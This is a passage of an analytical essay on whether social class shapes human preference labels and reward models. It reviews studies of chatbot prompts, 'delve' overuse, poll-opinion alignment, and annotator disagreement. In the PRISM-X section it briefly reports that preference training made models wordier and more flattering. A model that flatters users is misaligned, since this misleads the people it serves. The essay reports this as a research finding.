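People who placed themselves in a higher class wrote shorter requests with slightly more abstract words. The difference in concreteness fits Bourdieu's contrast between form and use, but it is less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Bassignana and colleagues suggest that upper-class people need fewer words because they know more of them, but this remains a guess, since they found no significant difference between the classes on their own measures of vocabulary. The upper group used chatbots more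 for coding, writing and data analysis, and the lower group more for brainstorming and general conversation, so some of the difference in style may come from the task.

The survey does not support the idea that higher status always goes with more elaborate language. It also contains some evidence that people in every class recognize the value of formal English. All three groups asked for help editing text, and the researchers' examples include requests to rewrite a passage "in formal English" and to make an email sound more professional. People who ask for this are anticipating how an employer or client will judge their writing. Someone can want a formal letter to a bank and still prefer a plain explanation from a chatbot, so these requests don't show which answers the same people would choose as annotators.

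A second study, *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined what models write. The researchers collected 3,677 Reddit posts and the captions of 1,094 YouTube videos, gave four models the first 25 words of each text, and asked them to continue it. They then compared each continuation with the original on 94 features of style, including word length, pronouns and sentence structure.

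The models adjusted their style only slightly to the opening words. When given the writer's social status, they adjusted more but often produced a caricature. On Reddit, for example, they used shorter words for lower-status writers than those writers used themselves, and longer words for upper-status writers. Two of the models also wrote longer continuations for upper-status writers, who in fact wrote less.

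The class difference is less certain than the summary of Bassignana and colleagues' paper suggests. They report that models are better at matching upper-status style, but the support comes from a side test on one model, Gemma, which came closer to the upper-status writers only when it had 80 words of the original text to work from. They also had to infer status from topics, taking lower-status writers from discussions of poverty, benefits and saving money, and upper-status writers from discussions of pursuits such as golf and sailing. They drew partly on Bourdieu to justify using hobbies, so their categories already assume some of what his theory says about class. Someone who posts about sailing may not be upper-status, and people asking for help with debt may write differently from people describing a holiday, whatever their class.

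The researchers tested all four models only after post-training, so their results can't show whether preference labels caused the mismatch. Participants in the 2025 survey did not have to choose between two answers. The direct evidence shows that class is related to how people write to chatbots, but how it affects the labels they give to standard and non-standard answers is still unknown.

### The dispute over "delve"

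Annotators may reject low-ranked dialects, but they may also be too fond of formal words, a possibility raised by the dispute over "delve". In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham remarked on social media that an email pitching a project had used the word, which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Many Nigerians replied that it was an ordinary word in their English. A few days later the journalist Alex Hern suggested in The Guardian that the models had picked up the vocabulary of workers in Africa, where "delve" was more common in business English and where AI companies had sent much of the work of human feedback.

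It is well established that language models overuse "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, analysed 26.7 million biomedical abstracts and found that "delves" rose from 0.2 to 14.4 occurrences per million words between 2020 and 2024. They identified 21 words, including "intricate", "showcasing" and "underscores", that had become much more common for no obvious scientific reason and that ChatGPT also overused when it wrote abstracts.

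Hern's explanation holds only if "delve" is more common in African English, African workers supplied much of the feedback, and those workers favoured answers containing the word. Juzek and Ward checked how common it was in the International Corpus of English, a set of comparable text collections from countries where people use English. They found no sign that the words they studied were especially frequent in any one variety of English.

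This counts only slightly against the claim, because each national collection has only about a million words. In a large collection of mostly news text the researchers also examined, "delve" and its other forms appeared about four times per million words. If Nigerians used them twice as often, the Nigerian collection would contain about eight instances, and chance could easily hide a difference between four and eight. Also, much of the text in the national collections is transcribed speech, whereas Hern was writing about business English.

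Evidence about who supplied the feedback is equally thin. Of the 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey for InstructGPT, only one was African, from Zimbabwe. The Kenyan workers in Time magazine's often-cited 2023 report labelled violent and abusive text to help OpenAI build a filter, rather than choosing the better of two answers. OpenAI has not published the nationalities of the annotators for its later models, many of whom may have been African.

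Juzek and Ward asked 201 participants in India to choose the abstract they preferred from each pair. ChatGPT had written both abstracts, one with several of the overused words and the other without them. Overall, participants had no significant preference. When an abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, they chose the version without the overused words about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had already learned to associate "delve" with AI, but admit that making ChatGPT use particular words may also have produced worse abstracts.

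Juzek and Ward improved the design in a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They had the pretrained and post-trained versions of a small Llama model continue the same 9,853 abstracts, and recorded which words the post-trained version used more often. The verb "underscore" rose from 4 to 125 per million words, and the adjective "nuanced" from less than 1 to 51. They then had the post-trained model write up to 500 versions of an abstract from the same notes, and paired a version that happened to contain many of these words with one that contained few. They discarded every version that used "delve" or another notorious AI word.

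The 400 people recruited came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, and 90% were from Africa. Excluding those who failed attention checks, worked too fast or did too few comparisons left 4,039 choices. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but the test they base this on treats every choice as independent, although each person made about 19. They also ran an analysis that allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 56%, which includes 50%, or no preference. The result also varied with the words. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", it won only 46.6% of the time.

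Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the models' habits. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised case, with β at 5, that gap would multiply the odds of the wordier version by about 1.6, whereas Llama's use of "underscore" rose nearly thirtyfold. Perhaps real annotators had stronger preferences than these participants, or training amplified the preference much more. Other parts of post-training, such as training models to imitate example answers, may also have contributed.

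Neither experiment had a comparison group of Americans or Europeans, so nobody yet knows whether African readers like these words more than other readers do. Juzek and Ward say that research has not substantiated the dialect explanation, and they suggest alternatives unrelated to region. Annotators tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Annotators who skim unfamiliar text may also take a scholarly word as a sign of quality. This would be a form of the deference that Bourdieu's theory predicts, though hurried people of any class might do it.

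Changes between models also weaken the dialect explanation. In Juzek and Ward's first study, ChatGPT's use of "delves" fell from 183 per million words with GPT-3.5 to 23 with GPT-4o mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. A stable regional vocabulary among annotators would not produce these changes, but a new group of annotators or a deliberate correction by OpenAI might.

### School English in Kenya

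Schooling may also link African annotators to formal vocabulary. The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' wrote a 2025 essay, *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, after people mistook his prose for a machine's. He traced his style to the compositions he wrote for Kenya's national primary school examination. Teachers rewarded an opening proverb, a wide vocabulary and an orderly structure, a standard he connected with the formal English of British colonial rule.

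Olang' gives one person's account, which includes no evidence of what annotators chose, but it suggests a more specific hypothesis than Hern's. If annotators reward what their teachers rewarded, they should favour formal words in general, not only those that are common in their region, and the preference should be strongest among people who did well in that kind of school. Researchers could test this by showing the same pairs of answers to Kenyans, Nigerians, Britons and Americans whose schooling they know. They would need to avoid words like "delve", which many people now reject on sight.

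The essay fits Bourdieu's comparison with a market, since prose that would have earned high marks in a Kenyan classroom made other readers suspect that a machine had written it. His idea of over-correction fits less well. It implies that the writer tried and failed to meet somebody else's standard, whereas many linguists regard Kenyan and Nigerian English as established varieties with their own norms. On that view, an annotator who likes "delve" is correctly applying a different standard from that of the people who complain about the word. Juzek and Ward note that workers in the Global South rarely influence English in richer countries. If these workers have done so, they did it while in insecure jobs and with little say over how companies used their judgments.

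## Whose survey opinions reward models favour

Pollsters record their respondents' education and income, so polls allow a more direct comparison between models and social groups than dialect does. Researchers can ask a model the same multiple-choice questions and check which group's answers its output most resembles. If preference labels reflect the opinions of the mostly well-educated people who make them, training on those labels should bring a model closer to educated respondents. An early study of language models seemed to show this, but a later study of reward models found almost the opposite.

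### Language models before and after human feedback

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American polls. The Pew Research Center had run the polls between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, religion, privacy and robots. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to the letter of each possible answer. They treated a model that gave A 60% and B 40% as a population in which 60% of people chose A, then compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Pew's respondents.

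Most of the questions had ordered answers, such as a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". The researchers therefore used the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least shifting of votes along the scale that turns one set of answers into the other. For questions with N possible answers,

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W(model, group) / (N − 1)]

Alignment here just means similarity between a model's answers and a group's. Suppose a question has four answers and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second is one step away and scores 0.67, while one that always picks the last scores 0.

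The table gives scores for two pairs of models. Each pair lists a base model first, then a later model from the same company tuned with human feedback.

| Respondents | OpenAI, davinci | OpenAI, text-davinci-003 | AI21, j1-grande | AI21, j1-grande-v2-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.827 | 0.812 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 | 0.788 | 0.789 |
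| Family income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Family income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |

The survey answers of OpenAI's base model were closest to those of people with little schooling and low incomes, while its tuned model's answers were closer to those of well-educated, high-income and liberal respondents. Santurkar and colleagues observe that the latter groups resemble the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, most of whom were young graduates. They add that OpenAI had not disclosed who labelled the data for its commercial models, so the resemblance does not establish the cause.

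The tuned model moved away from everyone, including the educated. Its score fell by 0.059 for postgraduates and by 0.117 for people who had not finished high school. The two OpenAI models are also a poor before-and-after comparison, because the company built the later one from a different base model. An intermediate version, text-davinci-002, already scored 0.016 higher for postgraduates than for the least educated, although OpenAI had tuned it on example answers written by people rather than on preference labels. At AI21, the education gap narrowed but did not reverse, and the model shifted only slightly towards liberals. Something in OpenAI's post-training probably changed which groups its models resembled, but these figures do not isolate the effect of the preference labels.

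### Seven reward models and the same polls

Reward models are a step closer to the annotators. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 of the poll questions. For each question, Elle showed a model the question, the list of choices and one of those choices as the answer, recorded the score r, and repeated this for every choice. Elle then turned the scores into shares of opinion with the softmax function:

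share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers)

When there are only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Elle used the alignment formula above to compare these shares with each group's answers, then ranked the groups for each reward model and averaged the ranks.

The reward models most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. They also closely matched people with family incomes under $30,000 and people who named a political party other than the main ones. They matched some religious groups and people with extreme political views less closely. The differences between groups were much too consistent to be due to chance.

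How well a model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people rated, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The order of the groups varied less from model to model. Elle measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the groups in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average over all pairs of models was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups, but only 0.42 for education and 0.45 for region. The result about income is therefore firmer than the result about less-educated southerners, which depends on education and region. But low income is a rough measure of class, since it covers students and pensioners as well as low-paid workers, and the polls did not ask about parents' occupations.

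Elle also tried to steer the reward models towards particular groups by adding a persona to the prompt. The persona was a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or an earlier poll question with the group's answer filled in. A model that could adapt should have moved towards poorer respondents' answers when the prompt mentioned a low income. The effects were between 0.06 and 0.15, on a scale where 0.1 is usually considered small, and most models matched a group better without the persona.

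Santurkar and colleagues had used the same three kinds of prompt on language models, most of which came somewhat closer to the target group but still matched some groups better than others. Reward models may respond less because they learn how good an answer is rather than what a person of a given background would say. Mire and colleagues' dialect requests had similarly little effect. Describing the user in the prompt therefore does not seem to offset a skew in the reward model.

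### Why the reward models did not favour the educated

Elle's results count against the simple prediction that graduate annotators produce a reward model with graduates' preferences, at least for opinions on public issues. The prediction could still hold if the seven models were unrepresentative, or if the polls or the calculation measured the wrong thing.

The models' age alone does not explain the difference. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and developers have since released much stronger reward models, but text-davinci-003, which did lean towards the educated, was even older.

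Some of the labels also came from AI. Starling learned from an AI model's judgments and UltraRM learned partly from AI judgments, while the three reward models from the OpenAssistant project learned mainly from human ones. If AI-written labels had caused the lean towards low-income respondents, the models trained mostly on human labels should have ranked the income groups differently. But the average correlation between the models was 0.91, so their rankings can't have differed much. This suggests that the lean has a cause all the models share.

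One possible explanation is pretraining. All four base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested had the same profile as Elle's reward models, in that within each category they were closest to people who had not finished high school, had incomes under $30,000, lived in the South, or named another party. Some of a language model's leanings can survive when developers turn it into a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained from Llama and Gemma, two families of language model, on identical preference labels. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. Shrinking the difference took roughly 100,000 labels or more. This shows that labels do not fully determine a reward model's values, but the words did not measure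 class. The experiment also found that the two families differed, whereas Elle found that models from several families were similar. Inheritance explains that similarity only if pretrained models in general share the same lean.

Survey opinions may also be a poor guide to an annotator's taste. Annotators mostly judge whether an answer is useful, accurate and well written, and few ever choose between "a great deal" and "a fair amount" as a reply to a question about gun owners. A reward model could favour graduates' prose while its scores for bare poll answers reflected little more than which phrases were common in its training data. That result would be consistent with Bourdieu's account, whose clearest predictions concern tone and form, but it would contradict any claim that human feedback pulls a model towards the educated in every respect.

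### Flat answers and the size of the scores

The most serious doubt is about how these opinions are calculated. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 language models. Many models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the answers, the base models gave every answer almost equal probability, whatever the question. Tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even spread than to those of the American population.

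A model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to agree with any group whose members are evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew polls as well. Among the income groups, the poorest respondents had the most evenly spread answers, and the base models seemed to represent them best. The researchers suggest that the apparent shift of tuned models towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could be an artefact too. Santurkar and colleagues had checked their results with the answer options reordered, but that does not remove the effect of an even spread.

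The tests behind this argument used language models, so applying it to reward models is an inference. It is plausible because the softmax function makes the spread of answer shares depend on the size of the scores. In a hypothetical survey, 55% of low-income people and 75% of high-income people prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that scores A 0.1 points above B gives A a share of 52%, so its alignment is 0.97 with the low-income group and 0.77 with the high-income group. Multiplying every score by 20 raises A's share to 88% and changes the alignments to 0.67 and 0.87. The model now seems closer to the high-income group, although it still ranks A first, as do most people in both groups.

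The size of reward scores varies widely between models. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) compared scores for sentences that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. The average difference per occupation was about 27 points for a reward model called Eurus and 0.002 for one called ArmoRM. Softmax would turn a 27-point gap into near-certainty and a 0.002-point gap into an almost even split. Neither model was among Elle's seven, but Elle's conversion treats a point as the same size in every model.

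The example may also help to explain the results for text-davinci-003, which usually gave a single answer more than 99% of the probability. A model that certain will look more like a group whose members mostly agree, provided that it picks their answer. Certainty cannot fully explain the political result, because the model gave 99% to approval of Joe Biden, and an equally certain model could have picked disapproval. For income, however, both the lean towards the poor and the later lean towards the rich could come from how certain the models were, with no change in which answers they preferred.

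Elle's data could settle much of this. Multiplying the scores by different constants would show whether the order of the groups changes, and adding a made-up model that gives every answer an equal share would show how much of the order comes from an even spread alone. A simpler test would drop the softmax function and count how often each group's most popular answer gets the highest score. Until someone runs these checks, the polls are weak evidence that reward models favour poorer people's opinions, and OpenAI's tuned model is weak evidence for the opposite.

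### When two measures of one bias disagree

Ghazaryan and Dönmez avoided the problem of scale by recording only which of two texts got the higher score. They tested 27 models. Sixteen were dedicated reward models, and most of the rest were language models whose preferences can be read as rewards. The study measured gender bias rather than class, but it did so in two ways, which shows how far a single test can be trusted.

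The StereoSet dataset pairs a sentence that fits a stereotype with one that contradicts it. WinoGender changes only a pronoun, for instance in a sentence about a technician telling a customer how to pay. The reward model ArmoRM looked almost perfectly neutral on WinoGender, where it scored the female version higher 51% of the time, but on StereoSet it scored the gender stereotype higher 67% of the time, the most of the five models the researchers studied closely. Across the 16 reward models, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.38, which could be due to chance.

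Averages can also hide biases. Skywork, another of the five, chose the stereotype in 51% of all StereoSet pairs, but the rate was 64% for pairs about gender, 58% for occupation, 43% for race and 40% for religion. Occupation is the closest of these categories to class. Twelve of the 16 reward models significantly preferred stereotypes about occupations, and none significantly preferred the reverse. But the published figures combine all jobs, from plumbers to mathematicians, so they don't show whether the bias is worse for working-class jobs.

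Both studies tested UltraRM, and their results for it agree. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that it chose the stereotype 68% of the time, more than any other model they tested, and Elle found that it favoured stereotypes for every social group in StereoSet. The other reward models Elle tested showed no common pattern.

Prompt wording also affected the results. InternLM2-7B, a reward model that had mostly avoided stereotypes, chose them 41% of the time when given only the opening sentence and 55% when the prompt also asked for a continuation. Elle used a single format for the main analysis of the polls and tried alternatives on only one question. The reward scores kept the same order on that question, but one question is too few to show that the ranking of social groups would hold under different wording.

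## How much of annotators' disagreement their background explains

To find out whether social groups label answers differently, researchers need judgments linked to information about the people who made them. Pew's polls don't provide these, because the respondents never judged a model's answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) published a set of them in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*.

### Who rated the answers in PRISM

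In late 2023, Kirk and her co-authors recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, of whom 1,396 then talked to language models. They aimed to match 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and recruited the rest through 33 national samples in other countries.

Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. In each, they wrote an opening message, received replies from up to four of 21 models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. They had no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so they had more room to apply their own taste than OpenAI's contractors did.

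The survey recorded age, gender, ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment status, fluency in English, and countries of birth and residence. It did not cover occupation, income or parents' background. Employment status cannot substitute for these, because a judge and a warehouse packer both count as "working full-time", and the category "student" does not distinguish students by family background.

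Education is more useful. About 59% of participants had a degree, so both groups are large enough to compare. But participants lived in 38 countries, and degrees are much rarer in some of them than in others. The group without degrees also includes people with some university education, many of whom may still have been studying. Among people of similar age in one country, having a degree would be a reasonable measure of schooling, though schooling is only one part of class. The main comparisons Kirk and colleagues published use gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region instead of education.

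Some of those groups ranked the models differently. One Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those from Africa. However, the dataset has only 60 people from Asia and 118 from Africa, and the order of the leading models also varied widely between random samples of 100 people. Participants also chose their own topics, so a group might have preferred a model because it handled the group's favourite subjects well.

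In another test, the researchers let a small sample choose one model for everybody. When they drew 100 American men, the rest of the population tended to like the chosen model less than the one chosen by 100 people drawn from the whole American sample. Even the most popular model won only 45% of the American conversations in which it appeared, so no model could have pleased most people.

The clearest evidence of disagreement comes from 40 cases in which two or more people happened to rate the same reply to the same message. The highest and lowest scores for each reply were 35 points apart on average. Three people asked whether God exists, got the answer "yes", and scored it 71, 17 and 17. When one person received the same reply twice, usually side by side from two versions of a model, the two scores differed by only 6 points on average. People therefore disagreed far more than an imprecise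 slider would produce, but these cases are too few to show whether background was the reason.

### Dividing disagreement into parts

Researchers can estimate how much background matters with a multilevel model, a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum of separate contributions. When annotator j, who belongs to group k, rates text i,

rating = overall average + text(i) + group(k) + annotator(j) + residual(i, j)

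The text part is how far people in general rate that text above or below average. The group part is how much higher or lower people of one background rate texts on average. The annotator part is how far one person's ratings typically differ from the group's average, perhaps because that person rates everything generously. The residual is whatever remains, including a person's particular reaction to a particular text and mistakes in using the slider.

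The model estimates the variance of each part, and a part's share of the variation is its variance divided by the total. For its share of the disagreement, the total excludes variation between texts, because that variation reflects what annotators have in common.

Suppose 1,000 graduates and 1,000 other people all score the same 50 answers, each out of 100, and the graduates' scores average 4 points higher. With two groups of equal size, the group variance is the square of half the gap, or 2² = 4. The other figures in the table are invented but plausible.

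| Part | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 15 | 225 | not counted |
| Group | 2 | 4 | 0.8% |
| Annotator | 10 | 100 | 19.8% |
| Residual | 20 | 400 | 79.4% |

One person's average over 50 answers has a variance of 100 + 400/50, or 108, around the group's average. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the gap between the groups is therefore √(108/1000 + 108/1000), or about 0.46. A gap of 4 points is more than eight times its standard error and is highly significant, yet group membership accounts for less than 1% of the disagreement. With only 50 people in each group, the same gap would no longer be significant, because significance depends heavily on how many people took part. The share of disagreement explained, which shows how much knowing someone's group would help to predict their rating, would not change.

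A difference between groups can do harm even if it explains only a small share of the disagreement. This simple model would also miss the kind of difference that Bourdieu's theory predicts, because it captures only whether a group's ratings are higher or lower on average. Someone who rates every answer 4 points higher still chooses the same answer from every pair. Class taste would make graduates rate ornate answers higher and plain answers lower, and these effects could cancel out in the group's average. They would then end up in the residual unless researchers added an interaction, a term that lets the effect of a group depend on the text.

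A difference between groups can be too small to predict much about any individual and still reverse the majority on a close comparison. Suppose that graduates rate ornate answers 6 points higher than other people do and plain answers 6 points lower. This interaction between education and style has a variance of 9, under 2% of the disagreement in the example. Yet if an ornate and a plain answer are otherwise equally good, and the residuals are normally distributed, about 58% of graduates and 42% of other people will choose the ornate one. The ornate answer then gets 55% of the votes in a pool that is 80% graduates, but 48% in a population that is 40% graduates.

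### Education in POPQUORN

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) compared annotators by education. Their dataset, POPQUORN, has 45,000 judgments from 1,484 people chosen to match the American population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. In another, 459 people each answered ten reading questions by highlighting part of a passage.

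Education made almost no difference to the offensiveness ratings. College graduates rated comments 0.02 points lower than people with only a high-school education, and people with graduate degrees rated them 0.05 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The gaps by race and age were larger. Black participants' ratings were 0.18 points higher than Asian participants', Hispanic participants' were 0.41 points lower, and people aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did.

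Education mattered more in the reading task, where a score of 1 meant a perfect match with the reference answer. People with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with only a high-school education, though the gaps by race reached 0.15. Pei and Jurgens link these gaps to unequal access to schooling and economic opportunity. Because the reading task had right answers, the effect of education there fits the explanation from expertise better than the one from taste. But judging whether a comment is offensive is very different from judging whether a paragraph is well written.

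The offensiveness results also have a statistical weakness, because the analysis allowed for differences between texts but not between individual annotators. It therefore treated 50 ratings by one person almost as if they came from 50 people. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated the analysis in *Who and What?*, this time allowing for differences between annotators as well. The table shows the difference between the first group's average rating and the second's, with its standard error in brackets.

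| Groups compared | Without annotator part | With annotator part |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian | +0.18 (0.04) | +0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic and Asian | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| Aged 60–64 and over 65 | +0.20 (0.05) | +0.19 (0.18) |
| Graduate degree and college degree | +0.07 (0.03) | +0.07 (0.09) |

All four differences were significant in the first version and none in the second. The differences hardly changed, but their standard errors more than tripled. The sample of 262 people was too small to tell whether background matters, so the new analysis does not show that it is irrelevant. The growth in the standard errors also implies that roughly a quarter of the disagreement came from lasting differences between individuals that their recorded traits did not capture.

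Neither study gives education's share of the disagreement, but the published errors allow a rough estimate. They imply that ratings of the same comment had a standard deviation of a little over one point. For two groups of equal size, a gap of 0.07 points between their average ratings would account for about 0.1% of the disagreement. The largest gap in the 95% confidence interval, about 0.25 points, would account for about 1%. These figures cover only average ratings, so education could still change how people react to particular kinds of comment.

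### Predicting one person's ratings

If background strongly shapes judgments, a model should predict an annotator's ratings better when it is given that person's background. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues tested this with ratings of toxic comments. Adding components for social groups to a model that learned each annotator's habits did not significantly improve its predictions. The paper's title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average.

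In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and another team trained language models to predict annotators' ratings on five tasks. Demographic profiles improved the predictions, but mostly because they helped the models identify individual annotators. If a dataset contains only one retired Asian man with a doctorate, his profile is enough to identify him. Other researchers have found that demographics do help, and Maurer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

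In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model gains from knowing one person's taste. They invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 of them compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second was a Llama model with only a description of the participant in its prompt. The researchers trained the third on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the fourth on the same ratings with a method that also learned each person's preferences.

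Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but the personalised one had only a marginal advantage over the pooled one. A prompt description with basic demographics also performed about as well as one with a detailed summary of the person's earlier ratings.

Most of what a model can learn from such ratings may be common to all participants. Training made both models wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, traits that people of many backgrounds seem to reward in a short conversation. But the original dataset has only about 50 ratings per person, which may be too few for a model to learn any one person's taste, so people's tastes may differ more than the comparison suggests.

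Background might also matter only for certain texts. To look for such interactions, Maurer and colleagues analysed four datasets of offensive or hateful language, including POPQUORN, with up to 19 annotator traits and more than 300 features of the texts. They used a statistical method that shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero, and examined those that remained.

In models of POPQUORN and a second dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, no annotator trait was retained as an effect on its own. Most of the retained effects were features of the texts, such as the number of hateful words. But a few traits changed how annotators reacted to a text. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In Measuring Hate Speech, which recorded education and income, the effect of hedging words such as "maybe" depended on the annotator's education. A theory of class taste predicts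 this kind of pattern, where education alters how people respond to a manner of speaking, but this is a single result from a model with 677 possible effects, and it concerns hate speech.

A third dataset, D3CODE, recorded how annotators in several countries rated their own socioeconomic status, which is closer to class than education alone. Status had effects in combination with country, for annotators from Egypt and China. To test how stable such findings were, the researchers divided 4,309 annotators into two similar halves who had rated the same comments. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement may come from individuals' reactions to particular texts, similar to the differences between readers of fiction that Marco and colleagues found without using social categories. If so, much of the disagreement would remain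 after corrections by social group.

### Labels that express no preference

Some of the variation that a multilevel model leaves in the residual may not reflect preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues base this argument on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but replied anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these replies non-attitudes. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer.

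Ghafouri and colleagues checked how common this is in preference data by finding 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%). They then classified the 44 pairs with identical exchanges. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, mostly because the content, such as a greeting, gave people nothing to have a preference about. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive.

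These 44 pairs are the ones where the scores disagreed, so they cannot show how often ratings are empty overall. The labels also depend on the researchers' view of what people can reasonably care about. For example, someone might sincerely like a stock greeting the first time they see it and find it tiresome the third time.

The paper's best-known figure comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of the requests. Their appendix gives smaller numbers for simulated panels of five people. The verdict changed on 17 requests when only the more consistent half could vote, and on 11 when only the less consistent half could.

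PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 changed verdicts are about 11%. The 18.6% appears to also include the 11 other changes, even though those came from removing the *consistent* annotators. Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some verdicts, especially on requests near the dividing line, so inconsistency probably explains only part of the 11%.

Their measure of consistency could also penalise careful judges. For each theme, such as self-harm, it compares the spread of a person's ratings on that theme with the spread of a random selection of the same person's ratings. Someone who rates one question about self-harm as dangerous and another as harmless will therefore look less consistent than someone who gives both the same score.

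Unreliable labels matter most to a class comparison if they come more from one class than another. In PluriHarms, annotators' traits, including education and income, barely predicted how consistent their ratings were. On a scale where 1 means that ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection, one step up in education changed the score by 0.008 and one step up in income by 0.003. Both effects were about the size of their standard errors or smaller. The analysis included only 97 people, so a modest difference is still possible. Researchers comparing classes could check whether one is less consistent by having everyone judge some pairs twice.

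Annotators may also understand the task in different ways. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeated questions would not reveal this problem, because each annotator could answer with perfect consistency. If the two interpretations were more common in different classes, the labels would show a class difference even among people who agreed about which answer was more informative and which was more supportive. Bourdieu made much the same complaint about opinion polls. Interviewing annotators about how they understood the instructions would help to separate differences in taste from differences in interpretation.

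### Do neutral conversations carry opinions?

A difference between groups' labels affects users only if training passes it on, and it might spread beyond the subjects that annotators judged. Researchers at Stanford tested this with PRISM. They took about 600 preference pairs from participants in each of four countries (the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico), using only conversations in which people could talk about anything and leaving out those about values and controversies. They trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model on each country's pairs by direct preference optimisation, then gave the four models international survey questions on unrelated subjects.

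Whichever country's labels the researchers used, the models' answers were closest to American and British opinion. If the labels had carried a national outlook, each model's answers should have been closest to opinion in its own country. The researchers scored similarity from 0 to 1 and compared each model's match with its own country to its average match with the other three. The American and British models matched their own countries better by about 0.02, while the Chilean model matched its own worse by 0.03 and the Mexican model by 0.02. All four confidence intervals included zero.

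The researchers also compared the style of the American and British models on neutral requests. Three of the 22 features differed reliably, but only slightly. The American model used more colons and a somewhat more varied vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. A program guessing the model from these features was right 52.7% of the time. The American model wrote 150 of the 290 texts, so always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time.

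The experiment compared countries, not classes, and it was a weak test because the model had only half a billion parameters and the data only 600 pairs. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 labels to shrink a difference inherited from pretraining. A larger version of the experiment could divide participants within one country by education and measure the style of the models' answers as well as the opinions they express.

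## Class preferences that enter before human feedback

The models trained on labels from four countries all stayed closest to American and British opinion, perhaps because the model they started from already leaned that way. Class preferences could also come from the starting model, since some groups wrote far more of the pretraining text than others. Developers may select more writing by educated or prosperous people, and that writing may praise what such people like.

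### A filter tested on school newspapers

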